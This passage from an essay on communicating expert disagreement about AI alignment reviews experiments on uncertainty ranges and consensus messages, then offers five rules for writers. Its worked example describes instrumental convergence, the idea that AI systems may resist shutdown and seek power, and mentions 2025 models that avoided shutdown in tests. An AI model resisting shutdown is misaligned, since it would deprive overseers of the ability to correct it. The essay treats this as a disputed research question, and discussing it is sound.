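Another version of the climate message added that 88% of experts consider climate change a crisis, but it was no more persuasive. One explanation in the paper is that 88% may be too low to convince people. Foundational claims about alignment have much less support, so a writer shouldn't expect a percentage to persuade many readers, though it can still show accurately where the experts stand.

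Readers seem to trust a numerical range more than a vague warning, as van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues found in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (2020). In their first experiment, 1,122 people read a short text about unemployment in Britain, tigers in India or global warming. One group saw only an estimate, such as 1,484,000 unemployed people. Another also saw a range, from 1,413,000 to 1,555,000. A third saw the estimate with a statement that the number "could be somewhat higher or lower".

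Average trust in the number was 4.52 with the estimate alone, 4.31 with the range and 3.51 with the vague sentence. The difference between the first two could be due to chance. *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* (Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues, 2023) reports a larger experiment on COVID-19 statistics, with 10,519 people. It found that a range may slightly reduce trust in the number but doesn't affect trust in its source.

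The reaction to the vague sentence may be partly sensible, since "somewhat higher" could mean almost anything. People also interpret ranges differently. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* reports that in several studies, between 25% and 49% of participants took ranges as a sign of honesty and competence, while between 8% and 20% took them as a sign of dishonesty or incompetence.

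These ranges described uncertainty about something that somebody had measured. When alignment researchers give estimates from 2% to 96%, the range shows how much they disagree, and readers may react to that quite differently. *A review of the effects of uncertainty in public science communication* (Gustafson and Rice, 2020) covers 48 experimental studies and separates these kinds of uncertainty. Error ranges and probabilities had positive effects or none. Most of the negative effects, such as lower credibility, came from experiments in which scientists disagreed, and the review found no case in which showing disagreement had a positive effect.

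This is a weaker reason to play down disagreement than it sounds, because the review counts a reduction in belief as a negative effect, and sometimes people ought to believe a claim less. If readers start out thinking that all experts expect AI to resist shutdown, learning that experts disagree should make them less sure.

Readers also make assumptions about who the experts are. Expert groups are usually more persuasive when they agree more, but this can reverse on a political question. When Americans read about an expert group that supported the Affordable Care Act, President Obama's health insurance law, they found the group less persuasive if its members agreed strongly, because they assumed that more of the members were Democrats. Once participants knew that the group was half Democrats and half Republicans, stronger agreement made it more persuasive. Readers who hear that "AI experts"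 agree about extinction may likewise wonder whether those experts all work in AI safety or for AI companies.

Combining these findings too neatly is risky. *The measurement of uncertainty in science communication* (2026) counts 68 different measures of uncertainty in 58 studies, so two experiments with similar descriptions may have measured different things. Also, none of the experiments above was about alignment.

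### Whether to admit disagreement at all

The philosopher Stephen John argues that openness can mislead people. Many non-experts wrongly imagine that good scientists follow strict rules and all reach the same answer. If they see scientists arguing and making judgement calls, they may conclude that something has gone wrong and reject a claim they had good reason to believe. A scientist who wants people to hold true beliefs might therefore do better to show them less of this process.

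John is probably right about how many people see science. In *Journalism and Public Trust in Science*, Schipani writes that the public sees scientists as people who supply indisputable facts and are trustworthy only when they agree. *Philosophical Challenges Facing Science Journalists* adds that scientists learn to tell relevant disagreements from irrelevant ones, while outsiders routinely take a range of opinions as a sign of ignorance.

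The usual reply is that people lose more trust when they discover a disagreement that experts hid. The climate scientists' emails leaked from the University of East Anglia in 2009 can support either side. Critics presented ordinary arguments between colleagues as proof of a cover-up, though later inquiries found no fraud. John could say that the public misunderstood the emails. Someone who favours openness could say that they would have been less shocking if people had been used to seeing scientists argue.

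The experiments above don't settle this, because none of them compared people who heard about a disagreement at the start with people who found out later that someone had hidden it. But John's argument is much weaker for alignment than for the climate. It assumes that scientists have a well-supported conclusion and that openness about disagreement would lead people to reject it. There is no such conclusion on the foundational questions of alignment. A writer who is confident that AI will be dangerous may feel that there is one, but a confident sceptic could hide the disagreement for the same reason.

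Hiding the disagreement is hardly practical. Alignment researchers argue on public forums, and anyone who searches for Yudkowsky's name will soon find people who think he is wrong. Writers can do more to correct a false picture of science, for example by mentioning that experts in young fields often disagree about the basics.

### Five rules

No single way of dividing the space works for alignment, but the evidence and arguments above support some more modest rules.

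1. Name the people and the question. "Most AI experts" could mean Field's 111 respondents or the 2,778 in AI Impacts' 2023 survey, and these groups answered different questions. As the experiment on the Affordable Care Act suggests, readers who don't know who the experts are will guess. A few words of the original question help too, such as the "always" in Field's statement about turning AIs off. If there is a number, give it instead of saying that there is some uncertainty.

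2. Say first what the two sides agree on. Northwestern University's *The dangers of balanced climate change reporting* describes research in which a statement of the expert consensus reduced the weight people gave to climate change deniers. The evidence that it has to come *first* is weaker. In Koehler's experiment on economists, it made no difference whether people saw the percentages before or after the comments. The better reason is that readers can't tell what a dispute is about until they know what isn't in dispute. The agreement has to be about the same claim, though, so near-unanimous support for safety tests wouldn't do.

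3. Give the reason for the split. Whether it comes from evidence, definitions or values tells readers what could resolve it. Gerken cites experiments in which people became more likely to accept global warming after reading how the greenhouse effect works, so some readers do respond to reasons. A reason also gives readers something to check, which a percentage doesn't.

4. Mark your own view. Dellsén thinks scientists who speak to the public should ideally report how opinion in their field divides and keep their own opinions to themselves. That would be a loss in alignment, where the people who know the arguments best are mostly parties to the dispute. They can give their opinion and say that it is theirs. They should also describe the other side's view in words its supporters would accept, as the participants in the Forecasting Research Institute's eight-week study had to do.

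5. Date the claim. The date that matters is when people answered the survey or when researchers ran the test. Dating AI Impacts' fourth survey by its publication would make the opinions look almost two years newer than they are.

### One claim written three ways

Instrumental convergence is a good test of these rules because the argument is short and experts disagree about it. Here it is as settled fact:

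> An AI system can't achieve any goal once someone has switched it off. Money, computing power and freedom from interference are also useful for almost any goal. As AI systems become more capable, they will therefore resist shutdown and try to gain power, even if nobody designed them to. Researchers call this instrumental convergence.

This version is clear and easy to remember, and readers learn how the argument works. But the word "therefore" hides the disputed inference that a system *will do* what would be *useful* to it, and readers have no way to notice that anything is missing.

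A journalist might write it as a debate instead:

> Experts disagree about whether AI will resist being switched off. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a leading AI safety researcher, says it will, because a system can't achieve its goals once it is off. The philosopher David Thorstad says this doesn't follow. He points out that money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank to get it.

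Readers now know that the claim is disputed and, from Thorstad's example, have some idea why, but they can't tell how many people are on each side. If they guess a roughly even split, they will be close to Field's result, but only by luck, because the paragraph would read the same if 97% of experts agreed with Yudkowsky. The paragraph also makes the two men seem to disagree about everything, though Thorstad doesn't need to deny that staying on would be useful.

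The third version follows the five rules. Its imaginary author leans towards Yudkowsky's side.

An AI system can do little for its goals once it is switched off, so staying on is useful for almost any goal. People on both sides of the debate can accept this, but they disagree about whether a capable system would act on it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expects AI to kill everyone unless its builders change course, thinks present training methods won't reliably give a system any concern strong enough to hold it back. The philosopher David Thorstad objects that a system could also care about what people want, and that this would weigh against staying on. In a survey published in 2025, about half of 111 AI researchers, engineers and students agreed that sufficiently advanced AI will develop drives for self-preservation and control. The rest disagreed or were neutral. Some AI models from 2025 avoided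 shutdown in tests, but researchers dispute whether they were protecting themselves or had misunderstood their instructions. I lean towards expecting trouble, mainly because nobody has shown how to train the right concern into a system more capable than we are.

Readers of this version can see which step is in dispute, what each side says about it and how one group of experts split. They also know which way the author leans and can allow for it. Someone who disagrees with the author could keep everything except the last sentence.

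But this version is three times as long as the first and much harder to remember, and some readers will stop before they reach the survey. It still leaves out that only 10% of the people Field invited replied. It also names one person on each side, so readers may take Yudkowsky's extreme pessimism as typical of everyone who worries about shutdown. Naming Christiano instead would reduce that problem, but it wouldn't work here because he holds the view in that sentence less firmly.

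Researchers could use Koehler's method to test whether the extra length is worth it. They could randomly assign each reader one version, then ask what share of the people in Field's survey agreed and which step of the argument is in dispute. The best version would be the one whose readers answered most accurately, whether or not it made them more worried about AI.

A writer with room for only one sentence can't follow all five rules but can still say which step is disputed: "An AI system would have a reason to resist being switched off, but researchers disagree about whether it would act on that reason."
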